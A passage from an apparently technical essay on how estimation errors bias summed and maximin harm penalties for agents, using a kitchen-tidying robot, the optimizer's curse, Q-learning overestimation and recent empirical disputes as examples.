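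A related problem arises even without estimation errors. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) constructs an example with two sources of data, one free of noise and one whose outcomes are partly random. A learner that minimizes its worst-case loss concentrates on the random source, because randomness that no predictor can remove still counts as loss. As a result, its loss on one of the sources is 0.21 higher than the best available predictor's. A learner that instead minimizes the largest such gap, called regret, keeps it to 0.03. Measuring a bystander's loss against the no-op likewise excludes losses that the robot did not cause, but it does not remove the robot's errors in estimating the difference.

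### Errors that several bystanders share

Errors in different people's loss estimates often have a common cause. If the robot overestimates how long it takes to search a cupboard, it overestimates the loss of every flatmate who will have to search. A designer who uses one language model to stand in for all the bystanders also risks shared errors, since the digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested resembled the generic model more than they resembled the people they represented.

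Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect on a maximum with two equally good options, in an example that Ben-Haim reproduces. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher one is too high on average. If the errors are always the same, the higher estimate is too high 50% of the time, and the bias disappears.

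The summed penalty behaves in the opposite way. Suppose two flatmates each lose 3 minutes, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 minute too high or too low. With independent errors, the maximum averages 3.5 minutes, and the sum is exactly right half the time. With identical errors, the maximum averages the correct 3 minutes, but the sum is always wrong, at 4 or 8 minutes instead of 6. With opposite errors, the sum is correct and the maximum is a minute too high. Opposite errors arise when the robot knows the total but not how it divides, for instance when it knows that the flatmates will spend six minutes in total looking for the salt but not which of them will spend longer looking.

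For larger groups, let every pair of errors have the same correlation r, between 0 and 1. Each error then splits into a shared part and an individual part,

eᵢ = σ × (√r × Z₀ + √(1 − r) × Zᵢ),

where Z₀ is one standard normal draw common to everybody and each Zᵢ is a separate draw for bystander i. *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026) uses the same decomposition. If all the true losses are equal, the shared part moves every estimate up or down together and averages zero, so only the individual parts bias the maximum. The bias is therefore

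c(n) × σ × √(1 − r).

*Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962) shows more generally how to get the averages and variances of ranked values under equal correlation from those for independent draws. The standard deviation of the sum is σ × √(n + n(n − 1)r), which grows almost in proportion to n once n is large. The table gives results for ten bystanders with equal losses, in units of σ.

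| Correlation r | Upward bias of the maximum | Standard deviation of the maximum | Standard deviation of the sum | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 0.59 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 1.46 | 0.64 | 4.36 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 7.42 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 9.54 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 1.00 |

When ten people truly lose three minutes each and σ is two minutes, independent errors give the maximum a typical error of 110% of its correct value and the sum one of 21%. These figures become 91% and 49% at a correlation of 0.5, and 72% and 64% at 0.9. With identical errors, both are 67%. The sum has the smaller relative error until the errors are identical, but a correlation of 0.5 already removes more than half of the gap.

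Even a weak correlation between errors limits how much averaging can reduce them. However many bystanders there are, the standard deviation of the average cannot fall below σ√r. With a correlation of 0.1, that floor is 0.32σ, so an average over a thousand people is about as noisy as an average over ten people with independent errors. According to Wainer, officials at the London Mint made the reverse mistake for nearly 600 years, treating independent errors as if they were shared. They weighed coins in batches of, say, 100 and allowed the batch a deviation 100 times the allowance for one coin, which would be right if every coin were off by the same amount. If the coins vary independently, the batch should be allowed only ten times the deviation of one coin. The excess let a dishonest mint keep its heaviest coins and melt them down for gold.

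Shared errors also make it easier to flag the right person, because an error that raises every estimate equally doesn't change their order. Smith and Winkler's figures for three options one standard deviation apart imply that the robot flags the right flatmate 73% of the time if the errors are independent. A correlation of 0.75 halves the individual part of each error, which has the same effect as doubling the gaps between the losses. The robot then flags the right flatmate 92% of the time, even though each estimate is as inaccurate as before.

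Negative correlation has the opposite effect, but it can only be weak in a large group. Owen and Steck's formulas allow a common correlation no lower than −1/(n − 1), which is −0.11 for ten people. At that limit, the errors in the sum cancel completely, and the bias of the maximum rises only from 1.54σ to 1.62σ.

### Counting only harms

The sum has been unbiased so far because errors in both directions could cancel. But this way of adding also lets one person's gain cancel another person's loss, which many designers will not want. They can prevent this by counting every negative loss estimate as zero before adding. For an unharmed person, errors then no longer cancel, because an apparent gain counts as zero while an apparent loss counts in full.

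Suppose an unharmed person's estimated loss has a normal error with standard deviation σ. If negative estimates are set to zero, the estimated loss averages σ/√(2π), or 0.40σ. For ten unharmed people, the sum of these false harms averages 4.0σ. The maximum averages 1.54σ, almost exactly the same as without the cut-off, because the cut-off changes the maximum only when all ten errors are negative.

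A penalty on absolute changes in value also counts apparent gains as losses, which doubles the false harm per person to 0.80σ. The table shows the average penalty, in units of σ, for groups in which the action affects nobody, assuming independent errors.

| Unharmed bystanders | Sum of harms only | Sum of absolute changes | Largest harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 1.5 |
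| 100 | 40 | 80 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 399 | 798 | 3.2 |

Correlation between the errors does not reduce the average sum of false harms. Each person's false harm averages 0.4σ regardless of the others' errors, so the total for ten people still averages 4.0σ if their errors are identical. In that case, the average largest false harm falls to 0.4σ.

Whether the sum is now worse than the maximum again depends on the penalty weight. With the same β for both rules, the sum always produces at least as much false harm, because a total of non-negative numbers can't be smaller than the largest of them. If the designer divides the sum by the number of bystanders, the false harm is 0.4σ for any group size, well below the maximum's 1.54σ for ten people. But adding people no longer brings the average's error toward zero, because only its random variation shrinks and the 0.4σ remains.

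The bias comes mainly from people whose true loss is close to zero. Someone who truly loses or gains σ contributes only 0.08σ of false harm, and someone who loses 2σ contributes less than 0.01σ, because their estimated loss rarely falls below zero. In the kitchen, where ten people lose three minutes each and σ is two minutes, cutting off at zero raises the average sum only from 30 to 30.6 minutes. If the robot also counts 100 neighbors whom its tidying doesn't affect, with the same error size, they add 80 minutes of false harm. The designer's choice of whom to count as a bystander can therefore change the sum more than the action's real effects do.

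The negative-change rule of Alamdari and colleagues has the same bias as an average of harms, so it produces a false harm of 0.4σ for ten equally weighted, unharmed people, before the caring coefficient α₂ scales it. Rewarding the agent for others' expected returns encourages it to help them, and Alamdari and colleagues wanted a version that discourages harm without rewarding help. They also quote an earlier argument that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everybody likes, which is a reason not to penalize absolute changes even when the estimates are perfect.

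A designer could instead add the signed estimates first and cut off only the total at zero. For ten unharmed people with independent errors, the false harm is then 1.3σ rather than 4.0σ. But some people's gains would again offset other people's losses, so an action that ruins one flatmate's dinner while saving the others a few minutes each could go unpenalized.

### Occasional huge errors

Normal errors are almost never very large. An error above 5σ occurs about three times in ten million, so a single estimate is unlikely to mislead a robot badly if its errors are normal. Real mistakes can be much larger. If the robot reads a person's delay of 180 seconds as 180 minutes, its estimate is sixty times the true value.

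Probability theorists separate these situations by how quickly the chance of an error falls as its size grows. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) gives the usual definition, in which a random variable X is heavy-tailed if the average of e^(sX) is infinite for every s above zero, and light-tailed otherwise. Normal errors are light-tailed. If two independent normal errors, each with standard deviation σ, add up to 10σ, each is most likely close to 5σ, with a standard deviation of about 0.7σ. With typical heavy-tailed errors, a very large total most likely consists of one large error and one ordinary one.

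This is the principle of a single big jump. Nair, Wierman and Zwart (2022), in *Catastrophes, Conspiracies, and Subexponential Distributions*, call a version of it the catastrophe principle. For independent, non-negative variables with the same distribution, it states that

P(largest > t) / P(sum > t) → 1 as t grows.

In other words, when the sum is extremely large, one member almost certainly accounts for it. Earthquake deaths follow this pattern. Earthquakes killed an estimated 320,600 people in 2010, about 316,000 of them in a single earthquake in Haiti. Most common heavy-tailed distributions satisfy the principle, though some unusual ones do not. The 2015 note shows that similar behavior can also occur with light tails.

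A sum of heavy-tailed errors therefore has much the same weakness as a maximum. Suppose each of ten errors is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ 99% of the time and 50σ the other 1%. This mixture is strictly light-tailed, but it behaves like a heavy-tailed distribution over the relevant range. At least one of the ten errors comes from the wide distribution 9.6% of the time, and if exactly one does, it accounts for over 99% of the variance of the sum. The typical error of the sum rises from 3.2σ to 16σ, and that of the maximum from 1.6σ to about 11σ. Averaging still helps, because it reduces the typical error to 1.6σ, but this is five times what the average's error would be without the rare large errors.

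Averaging helps less when the tails are even heavier. Suppose the chance of an error above x falls in proportion to 1/x^1.5, with equally heavy tails in both directions, so that the errors have a finite average but an infinite variance. With ten times as many bystanders, the largest error and the summed error are both typically about 4.6 times as large. The average error typically falls to only 46% of its former size, compared with 32% when the variance is finite. If the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which has heavier tails still, an average over any number of people is spread just as widely as a single estimate.

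Such errors also undermine the guarantees that Cousins proved, which depend on the limit r on any observed loss. If a designer has to make r a hundred times larger to allow for rare mistakes, the agent needs 10,000 times as many observations for the same guarantee. Cousins notes that other conditions can usually replace the limit, but all of Cousins's examples require light tails.

Statisticians describe resistance to huge errors by the breakdown point, the largest fraction of the data that can take arbitrary values while the result stays bounded. *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) shows that both the average and the maximum have a breakdown point of zero, since one sufficiently large value can make either arbitrarily large. The same is true of a sum, which is the average multiplied by the number of values.

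The two rules differ when the huge error is negative. Suppose ten flatmates each lose three minutes, and the robot records a loss of 180 minutes for one of them. The sum averages 207 minutes instead of 30, and the maximum is 180. If the robot instead records a saving of 180 minutes for that person, the sum averages −153, so an action that harms everybody appears to be a large benefit. The maximum averages 6.0 minutes, compared with 6.1 without the error, because it now comes from the other nine. It can fall without limit only if all ten estimates are far too low. A sum that counts only harms is also protected, because a huge underestimate can at most remove that one person's loss from the total.

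Neither rule protects against a huge overestimate. The median of ten estimates stays bounded even if up to four of them are arbitrarily wrong, so its breakdown point is 40%. But the median also stays low if the action truly devastates four of the ten people. Dropping only the highest estimate gives some protection and ignores less real harm, but it still misses a catastrophe that befalls one person. An agent cannot tell from the numbers alone whether an estimate of 180 minutes is a units mistake or a correct estimate for a flatmate who will be locked out for three hours.

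## Choosing the action with the lowest estimated penalty

When an agent picks the action with the lowest estimated penalty, it tends to pick one whose harm it has underestimated. This bias is called the optimizer's curse. A summed penalty involves only this selection. A maximin penalty also takes the largest loss estimate within each action, which overstates harm and so works against the underestimate.

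In *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) derive this underestimate from Jensen's inequality for a decision maker who minimizes an average cost estimated from data. Van Hasselt describes a machine learning case in which two researchers tried many settings of a classifier on an artificial problem. The true error rate was 50%, but the lowest estimate was 41.7%.

### Ten actions and ten bystanders

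Suppose a robot can choose among ten actions, each of which affects ten bystanders and harms none of them. All 100 loss estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ.

With the summed penalty, each action's total is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of σ√10, or 3.16σ. The lowest of the ten totals exceeds a given value only if all ten do, so its median is the value that a single total exceeds with probability 0.5^(1/10) = 0.933. That value is 1.50 standard deviations below zero, so the chosen action typically has a total of −1.50 × 3.16σ = −4.7σ. The robot therefore estimates that a harmless action benefits bystanders by an average of 0.47σ each.

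With the maximin penalty, an action's penalty is below x only if all ten of its estimates are, which has probability F(x)¹⁰. The lowest of the ten penalties is above x with probability (1 − F(x)¹⁰)¹⁰. This equals one half when F(x)¹⁰ = 0.067, or F(x) = 0.763, so the median of the lowest penalty is 0.72σ. The largest error for a single action averages 1.54σ, but choosing the lowest of ten such penalties reduces the average to about 0.7σ.

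In the kitchen example, suppose ten people each truly lose three minutes under all ten arrangements, and σ is two minutes. The lowest estimated maximin penalty is typically 4.4 minutes, while the true penalty is 3 minutes. The lowest estimated summed penalty is typically 20.5 minutes, while the true penalty is 30 minutes.

The same formulas give the medians for other numbers of actions and bystanders, in units of σ. The correct value is always zero.

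| Actions | Bystanders | Maximin penalty of the chosen action | Summed penalty of the chosen action | Sum per bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.20 | −1.7 | −0.17 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.72 | −4.7 | −0.47 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.27 | −7.8 | −0.78 |
| 1,000 | 10 | −0.04 | −10.1 | −1.01 |
| 10 | 3 | −0.24 | −2.6 | −0.87 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.93 | −15.0 | −0.15 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2.78 | −47 | −0.05 |

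Having more actions to choose from lowers both penalties. Adding bystanders raises the maximin penalty and pushes the summed penalty further below zero, although its error per bystander shrinks.

The maximin penalty can be too high or too low, depending on whether selecting the worst-off bystander or selecting the lowest-penalty action has the stronger effect. An action appears to harm nobody only if the estimates for all n bystanders are below zero, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The two effects therefore cancel at the median when (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ᵐ = 1/2, where m is the number of actions. That takes about five actions with three bystanders, 710 with ten and 727,000 with twenty. Ten objects that can each go in four places allow over a million arrangements, but many of these would share errors, so the effective number of actions is smaller.

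### A misstated penalty or a wrong choice

A badly misstated penalty need not lead to a bad decision. In the example above, the robot can't choose wrongly, because every action is harmless. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate the two problems for experiments that compare treatments. Their regret is the true value lost by not choosing the best option. For an agent that minimizes harm, their identity becomes

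(true harm of the chosen action − its estimate) − (true harm of the best action − the same estimate) = regret.

Smith and Winkler's three options can be treated as actions with different true penalties. When those penalties are one standard deviation of the penalty error apart, the average underestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, of which regret accounts for 0.32. When they are three standard deviations apart, the average underestimate is only 0.07 standard deviations, and nearly all of it is regret from the 2% of cases in which the agent chooses wrongly.

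How often each rule leads to a wrong choice depends on how the harm is distributed. Suppose a robot compares a harmless action with one that harms each of ten people by 0.5σ. It picks the harmless action 87% of the time with the sum and about 73% with the maximum. If the second action instead harms one person by 3σ and the others not at all, the figures are 75% with the sum and 92% with the maximum.

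A bias that is the same for every action doesn't change their order. But the bias of a maximin penalty is the same only if the actions affect equally many people, distribute the losses similarly and have equally accurate estimates. Suppose all ten flatmates lose 3 minutes each under one arrangement, while under another, one flatmate loses 4 minutes and the rest lose nothing. With perfect estimates, the first has the lower maximin penalty. With an error size of 2 minutes, the first arrangement's penalty averages 6.1 minutes and the second's only 4.5, because a large error in any of the ten equal losses can raise the maximum. The robot then picks the second arrangement 79% of the time, although its largest true loss is greater. Noise thus makes the maximin rule favor concentrated harm over evenly spread harm, which the rule is meant to prevent.

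Even a common bias matters when the robot compares an action with something that lacks the bias, such as the task reward or the no-op. If losses are measured against the no-op, the no-op has a penalty of exactly zero. Suppose the ten harmless actions bring no task reward, so the robot acts only if some penalty is below zero. With the maximin penalty, it acts only if all ten estimates for some action are negative, which happens about 1% of the time. With the sum, it stays idle only if all ten totals are positive, which happens once in 1,024 times, so it almost always acts to gain a benefit that doesn't exist.

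The curse can also occur when the robot has only one action to compare with the no-op. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) considers a change that makes things worse by one standard deviation of its measurement error. The error averages zero across all measurements, but 1.53 standard deviations across those in which the change looks like an improvement. For a penalty summed over ten people, one standard deviation is 3.2σ. If an action's true total harm is 3.2σ, a robot with no task reward to gain chooses it over the no-op 16% of the time, and when it does, it underestimates the harm by 4.8σ on average.

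### Actions that affect more people, or people the agent knows less about

Estimation errors affect the two rules differently. Suppose two actions are harmless, but one affects two people and the other affects 100, and all the errors are independent and of equal size. The largest of the 102 estimates is equally likely to belong to any of these people, so the second action has the higher maximin penalty 98% of the time. The two actions are equally likely to have the lower summed penalty.

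This changes when the robot has more actions to choose from. Suppose five harmless actions affect two people each and five affect 100 each. The estimated totals for the larger groups vary about seven times as much, so a robot with a summed penalty picks an action that affects 100 people 94% of the time. A robot with a maximin penalty almost never picks one of those actions.

Replacing a bystander the robot knows well with one it knows little about has a similar but weaker effect. Suppose ten harmless actions affect ten people each, and in five of them the error for one person is 5σ instead of σ. A robot choosing fairly would pick one of these five actions half the time. Instead, it picks one of them 76% of the time when it minimizes the sum and 40% of the time when it minimizes the maximum. Using the sum therefore makes the robot more likely to affect people it has rarely observed, while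 using the maximum makes it less likely to.

*The best cause will disappoint you*, a blog post by titotal, shows how much the first tendency can worsen choices. Its model compares 15 well-studied charity programs with 15 speculative ones. The true effects of all 30 come from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved, but the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 50 lives for the well-studied programs and 200 for the speculative ones. The program with the highest estimate is speculative 93% of the time, and the well-studied program with the highest estimate would usually have been better. Ignoring the speculative programs saves nearly twice as many lives on average. The same problem, with the signs reversed, affects an agent that minimizes total estimated harm. But the comparison assumes that both groups are equally good on average, and an agent with other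 evidence about the little-known actions should use it.

### Overestimation in learned value functions

The examples so far assume that each loss estimate is correct on average. An agent that learns value functions may not have such estimates, because a common learning algorithm takes a maximum of its own. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterward. After each step, it moves this estimate toward the target

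r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′),

where r is the reward just received and s′ is the next state. If the estimates for s′ are noisy, their maximum is too high on average.

Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, calculate the bias for M equally good actions whose errors are independent and evenly distributed between −τ and τ. On average, the target is too high by γτ × (M − 1)/(M + 1), or 0.82γτ for ten actions. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the error compounds because overestimated targets lead to overestimated values, which enter later targets. With ten actions and a discount factor of 0.9, fresh errors of this size at every step would eventually produce an overestimate of 0.82 × 0.9τ/(1 − 0.9), or 7.4τ.

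*Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) offers some theoretical support for this asymmetry. It derives separate upper limits on the size of positive and negative errors as they shrink during learning. The limit for positive errors is looser because the maximum can amplify them. But these are only upper limits, so positive errors need not last longer in every run.

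van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates. One selects the best next action, and the other supplies that action's value. *Suppressing Overestimation in Q-Learning through Adversarial Behaviors* (2023) writes the target for the first set as r + γQ₂(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q₁(s′, a). An action that ranks first in Q₁ by luck gets no help from the same luck in Q₂ if their errors are independent. Double DQN, a version for neural networks, reduced overestimation by a factor of three to five across 49 Atari games and improved median performance by 20%, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*.

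The same idea, called a double estimator, could correct a maximin penalty. The robot would use half of its observations to flag a bystander and the other half to estimate that person's loss. van Hasselt proved that such an estimate is unbiased when all the options are equal, which is the worst case for an ordinary maximum. When the options differ, the estimate is too low on average if the robot could select the wrong one from the first half.

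The double estimator's error can be larger than the one it replaces. When three flatmates truly lose 1, 3 and 5 minutes and σ is two minutes, the maximin penalty averages 5.4 minutes, compared with a true largest loss of 5. Halving the data raises σ to 2.8 minutes, so the robot more often picks the wrong person as the worst off, and the double estimate averages about 4.1 minutes. The robot can swap the halves and average the two results, which makes the estimate less variable but doesn't change its bias.

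Lan and colleagues' Maxmin Q-learning keeps N estimates of each action's value, takes the lowest estimate for each action, and then takes the highest of these minimums. For ten equally good actions, their formula gives a bias before discounting of 0.82τ with one estimate, 0.46τ with two, 0.19τ with three, almost exactly zero with four, and −0.40τ with eight. These figures hold τ fixed. If the N estimates have to share the same data, τ grows in proportion to √N.

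A maximin penalty uses this calculation with the signs reversed, taking a maximum over bystanders and then a minimum over actions. Four bystanders correspond to the four estimates, so the biases from the two steps cancel almost exactly when the robot has ten equally harmless actions. A designer can choose N to remove the bias, but the number of bystanders depends on the situation.

Overestimation can sometimes help an agent learn. Lan and colleagues built a small environment in which one choice leads to a fixed reward of zero and another leads to eight actions with very noisy rewards. When the noisy rewards were slightly positive on average, ordinary Q-learning found the best policy fastest, because overestimation encouraged it to explore those actions. Double Q-learning settled on a worse policy. When the noisy rewards were slightly negative on average, double Q-learning was fastest. An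 agent uses the values themselves to calculate a penalty, so an error that speeds up learning can still misstate a loss.

### Subtracting biased values from a baseline

A loss is the value of the baseline state minus the value of the state after the action, so a bias that raises both values equally cancels out. The biases will often be unequal, because the robot usually knows the baseline state better than the state after an unusual action, especially if the baseline is the result of doing nothing. Q-learning then overestimates the value of the less familiar state more and understates the loss.

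Suppose a flatmate has ten equally good ways to make dinner both before and after the robot tidies, so the true loss is zero. The errors in the estimated values are evenly distributed between −1 and 1 minute in the familiar kitchen, and between −3 and 3 minutes in the rearranged one. The formula of Lan and colleagues gives these average errors, in minutes:

| Estimates per action | Value of the familiar kitchen | Value of the rearranged kitchen | Resulting loss |
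|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.82 | +2.45 | −1.64 |
| 2 | +0.46 | +1.38 | −0.92 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| 8 | −0.40 | −1.21 | +0.81 |

The rearrangement appears to save the flatmate 1.6 minutes with one estimate, but to delay them by 0.8 minutes with eight. A remedy for overestimation can therefore turn a bias toward unfamiliar states into a bias against them. The number of options also affects the bias. If the robot removes most of the flatmate's ways to make dinner but leaves the best one, the estimated loss is too large, because the baseline value is the maximum of more estimates and so has the larger bias.

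The agent also subtracts each bystander's estimated value from the same baseline for every action. If it overestimates a flatmate's baseline value by two minutes, that flatmate's loss is two minutes too high under every action. This raises every summed penalty by the same amount, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change, but they all look worse than the no-op. With a maximin penalty, the agent may treat that flatmate as the one who loses most under every action, which can hide differences in how the actions affect everyone else.

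Hu and Tang analyze a similar shared error in language models that rewrite their own instructions. Each new version must beat the current one on a small set of test questions. If the current version won partly by luck on those questions, its inflated score lowers the measured gain of every later candidate that doesn't share the luck. Hu and Tang call this possible effect "lock-in". Their data are consistent with it but do not isolate it as the cause.

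### Recent measurements of the curse

Researchers now dispute how large the winner's curse is in practice. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers in *Management Science* that estimated a model from data, used it to choose decisions and reported how much those decisions would improve results. In 53 of them, the reported improvement relied on a model's predictions of unobserved outcomes, and in 35 that model was the same one used to choose the decisions.

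Bastani and colleagues then simulated a program that assigns refugees to 43 places in the United States so that as many as possible find work. They designed the simulation so that no assignment could raise the expected employment rate. Models trained on 33,000 simulated refugees still predicted gains of around 60%, within the 22% to 75% range that published studies had reported for real refugees.

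Using separate data to choose an action and to evaluate it does not guarantee a correct answer. A double estimator works if the two sets of errors are independent, but two models of the same kind can make the same mistake. In one example, a treatment works better as the dose rises, until its benefit collapses just below the maximum dose. A straight line fits almost all of the data, but it predicts that the maximum dose is best and has a large benefit, when the true benefit is zero. A second line fitted to new data makes the same prediction. Similarly, a robot whose model underestimates how hard it is for short people to reach high shelves would keep choosing those shelves, and a second copy of the model would not reveal the error.

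Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), who produced one of the published refugee studies, replied in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. They re-estimated the gain using three methods that rely on the actual outcomes of refugees who happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them. The original model had predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points over an employment rate of 33.7%. The three methods gave gains of 9.6, 10.8 and 14.2 points for the same assignments. They conclude that the curse did not produce the original result, and suggest that their models may have avoided it by pulling predictions toward the average.

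Their evidence makes it less likely that the gain is entirely imaginary, but it doesn't rule out a substantial overestimate. The 95% interval for the first check runs from −4.5 to 23.6 points, and the third interval also includes zero. In a second dataset, one check gave 4.3 points, compared with the model's prediction of 8.4. The simulation shows that the method can report large gains when there are none, but not that it did so for these refugees.

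Hu and Tang measured the curse more directly by scoring the language models' rewritten instructions on 600 questions not used in the selection. When the models chose among rewrites using 16 questions, the chosen rewrite scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on the other 600. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Most of the models were small, but the overstatement also appeared with a newer model and in two widely used tools for optimizing instructions.

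More cautious rules for accepting a rewrite did not improve the final results over keeping whichever version scored better. Berman and colleagues similarly found that the best method for estimating was not the best for choosing in simulated experiments with two treatments. Choosing with half of the data and evaluating with the other half, then swapping the halves, gave the least biased estimates when the treatments were equal. When the treatments differed, the uncorrected averages led to the best choices because they used all of the data to compare the options.

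## When the agent does too little, and when its behavior keeps changing

An agent with a penalty acts only if the task reward exceeds the penalty. When every bystander would lose the same amount, a robot with a maximin penalty needs, on average, a task reward above

β × (largest true loss + c(n) × σ),

where c(n) × σ is the upward bias for n bystanders. This bias makes the robot overcautious. It also makes the robot's behavior unstable, because the errors that create it can change which bystander the robot flags.

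### How much reward the agent needs before it acts

Suppose tidying costs every bystander 3 minutes, σ is 2 minutes and β is 1 point per minute. With perfect estimates, the robot would tidy for any reward above 3 points. The table shows what happens with noisy estimates as the number of bystanders grows, and its third column assumes a reward of 8 points for tidying.

| Bystanders | Average reward needed | Chance of acting for 8 points | Average reward needed if the no-op has equal errors | Average reward needed if the no-op has errors half as large |
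|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.1 | 94% | 3 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 54% | 3 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.2% | 3 | 6.2 |

Nobody loses more in the last row than in the first, but the robot goes from nearly always tidying to almost never tidying. If the summed penalty were divided by the number of bystanders, the average reward needed would be 3 points in every row.

The second and third columns assume that doing nothing has a penalty of exactly zero. In the last two columns, the robot measures losses against the kitchen as it was that morning, so it also has to estimate the losses from doing nothing. The true losses are zero, but the largest estimate is again too high. If the errors are the same size for both options, the two biases cancel on average. The last column shows the more likely case, in which the robot estimates the losses from doing nothing more accurately, so part of the bias remains.

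The biases also fail to cancel if doing nothing harms one person much more than the rest. Suppose that one of ten people loses 10 minutes if the robot does nothing, while all ten lose 8 minutes each if it tidies. The largest loss is smaller with tidying, but noise again makes the maximin rule favor concentrated harm. The estimated penalty averages 11.1 minutes for tidying and 10.0 for doing nothing. Without a task reward for tidying, the robot usually does nothing, and the worst-off person loses 10 minutes instead of 8.

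### Maximin rules that ignore the data

Economists have found a more extreme preference for inaction in a related problem. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, studied a policy maker who must decide whether to replace the status quo with a new policy. The policy maker has data with normally distributed errors, and even unlimited data might not reveal which option is better. A rule turns the data into a share a of the population that gets the new policy. Welfare in state of the world θ is

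W(a, θ) = a × W(1, θ) + (1 − a) × W(0, θ),

where W(1, θ) is welfare under the new policy and W(0, θ) is welfare under the status quo. A maximin rule has the highest expected welfare in its worst state. Montiel Olea and colleagues proved that keeping the status quo, whatever the data show, is such a rule under a mild condition. The argument has three steps:

1. In any state where the new policy is no better, no rule can achieve more than the status quo does.
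2. The worst case of every rule is therefore no higher than the lowest status quo welfare among those states.
3. Always keeping the status quo reaches this limit, provided that the status quo does not have even lower welfare in some state where the new policy is better.

The condition in the third step holds if welfare under the status quo is known and the new policy is no better in at least one state.

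Their maximin ranges over possible states of the world, not over persons, so the result does not directly apply to a maximin penalty. A robot whose penalty is the largest loss across persons does respond to data. With four times as many observations, σ falls from two minutes to one, and the reward needed with 100 bystanders falls from 8.0 to 5.5 points.

The result is closer to the worst-case rule of Alamdari and colleagues, which takes the minimum over every value function with nonzero probability. Observations with normally distributed errors can make a wrong guess extremely unlikely, but they never reduce its probability to zero, so a robot that followed this rule strictly would keep planning for the same worst guess no matter how long it watched the flatmates.

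Maximin's preference for the status quo depends on treating the status quo as safe. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that if both options are uncertain and could be arbitrarily bad, typically every rule is optimal under maximin, so the criterion gives no guidance. Fixing the penalty for a no-op at zero likewise favors inaction by assumption.

Minimax regret, which minimizes the largest expected regret, avoids this problem by counting missed benefits as well as harms. In one example, a policy maker has estimates of a policy's effect in other countries, and knows the maximum amount by which the effect in the most similar country could differ from the effect at home. If this maximum is less than about 1.25 standard errors of that country's estimate, the minimax-regret rule adopts the policy whenever a weighted sum of the estimates is positive. If the maximum is larger, every minimax-regret rule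 that Montiel Olea and colleagues derived applies the policy to only part of the population when the evidence is close to balanced. The maximin rule never adopts the policy in either case.

### When the flagged bystander keeps changing

A maximin penalty can also make an agent change its behavior when nothing in the world has changed. Smith and Winkler's example of three unequal options gives a rough idea of how often this happens. Suppose three flatmates have evenly spaced losses and the robot makes new, independent estimates every evening. The chance that it flags a different person from one evening to the next can be calculated from its chances of flagging each one.

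| Distance between losses, in units of σ | Chance of flagging the right person | Chance that the flagged person changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% (all three tie) | 67% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 61% |
| 1.0 | 73% | 42% |
| 2.0 | 92% | 15% |

If σ is two minutes and the losses are 0.8 minutes apart, the robot flags a different person on about six evenings in ten. If it then rearranges the kitchen to suit that person, the flatmates can't learn where anything is. A penalty that scores each arrangement separately does not include this harm.

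The flagged person changes less often if the robot keeps its old observations. Suppose two flatmates have equal losses. If the robot uses only its newest observation of each, the flagged person changes half the time. If it averages all its observations, the chance that the next pair changes the flagged person is 25% after one observation of each flatmate, 10% after ten and 3% after 100.

The changes have a sharper effect when the agent adjusts its behavior in small steps, as most machine learning systems do in training. Each step to improve a sum combines the directions of improvement for everybody, while a step to improve a maximum follows only the flagged person's direction and can reverse when the flag moves to someone else.

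Suppose the robot sets the height of a shelf. Each centimeter up slows a short flatmate by one second, and each centimeter down slows a tall flatmate by one second. The maximin penalty is lowest at the height where their losses are equal. If the loss estimates have errors of 5 seconds and the shelf is 2 centimeters too high, the robot misjudges which flatmate loses more 29% of the time, and moves the shelf further up. If it moves the shelf 1 centimeter at a time, the shelf never settles and is typically about 1.5 centimeters from the right height.

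Under a summed penalty, the flatmates' losses offset each other exactly, so the robot leaves the shelf where it is. Errors in the size of either loss do not change this. But the robot also leaves the shelf in place when the short flatmate can barely reach it. The sum is more stable here because it doesn't depend on how the harm is divided, so neither real changes in the division nor noise affect it.

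### Training on whichever skill is worst

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this instability in a language model in *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters to imitate three stronger "teachers", one each for mathematics, code and following instructions. In each domain, the loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the teacher's. The training program estimates these losses from a limited number of answers per step.

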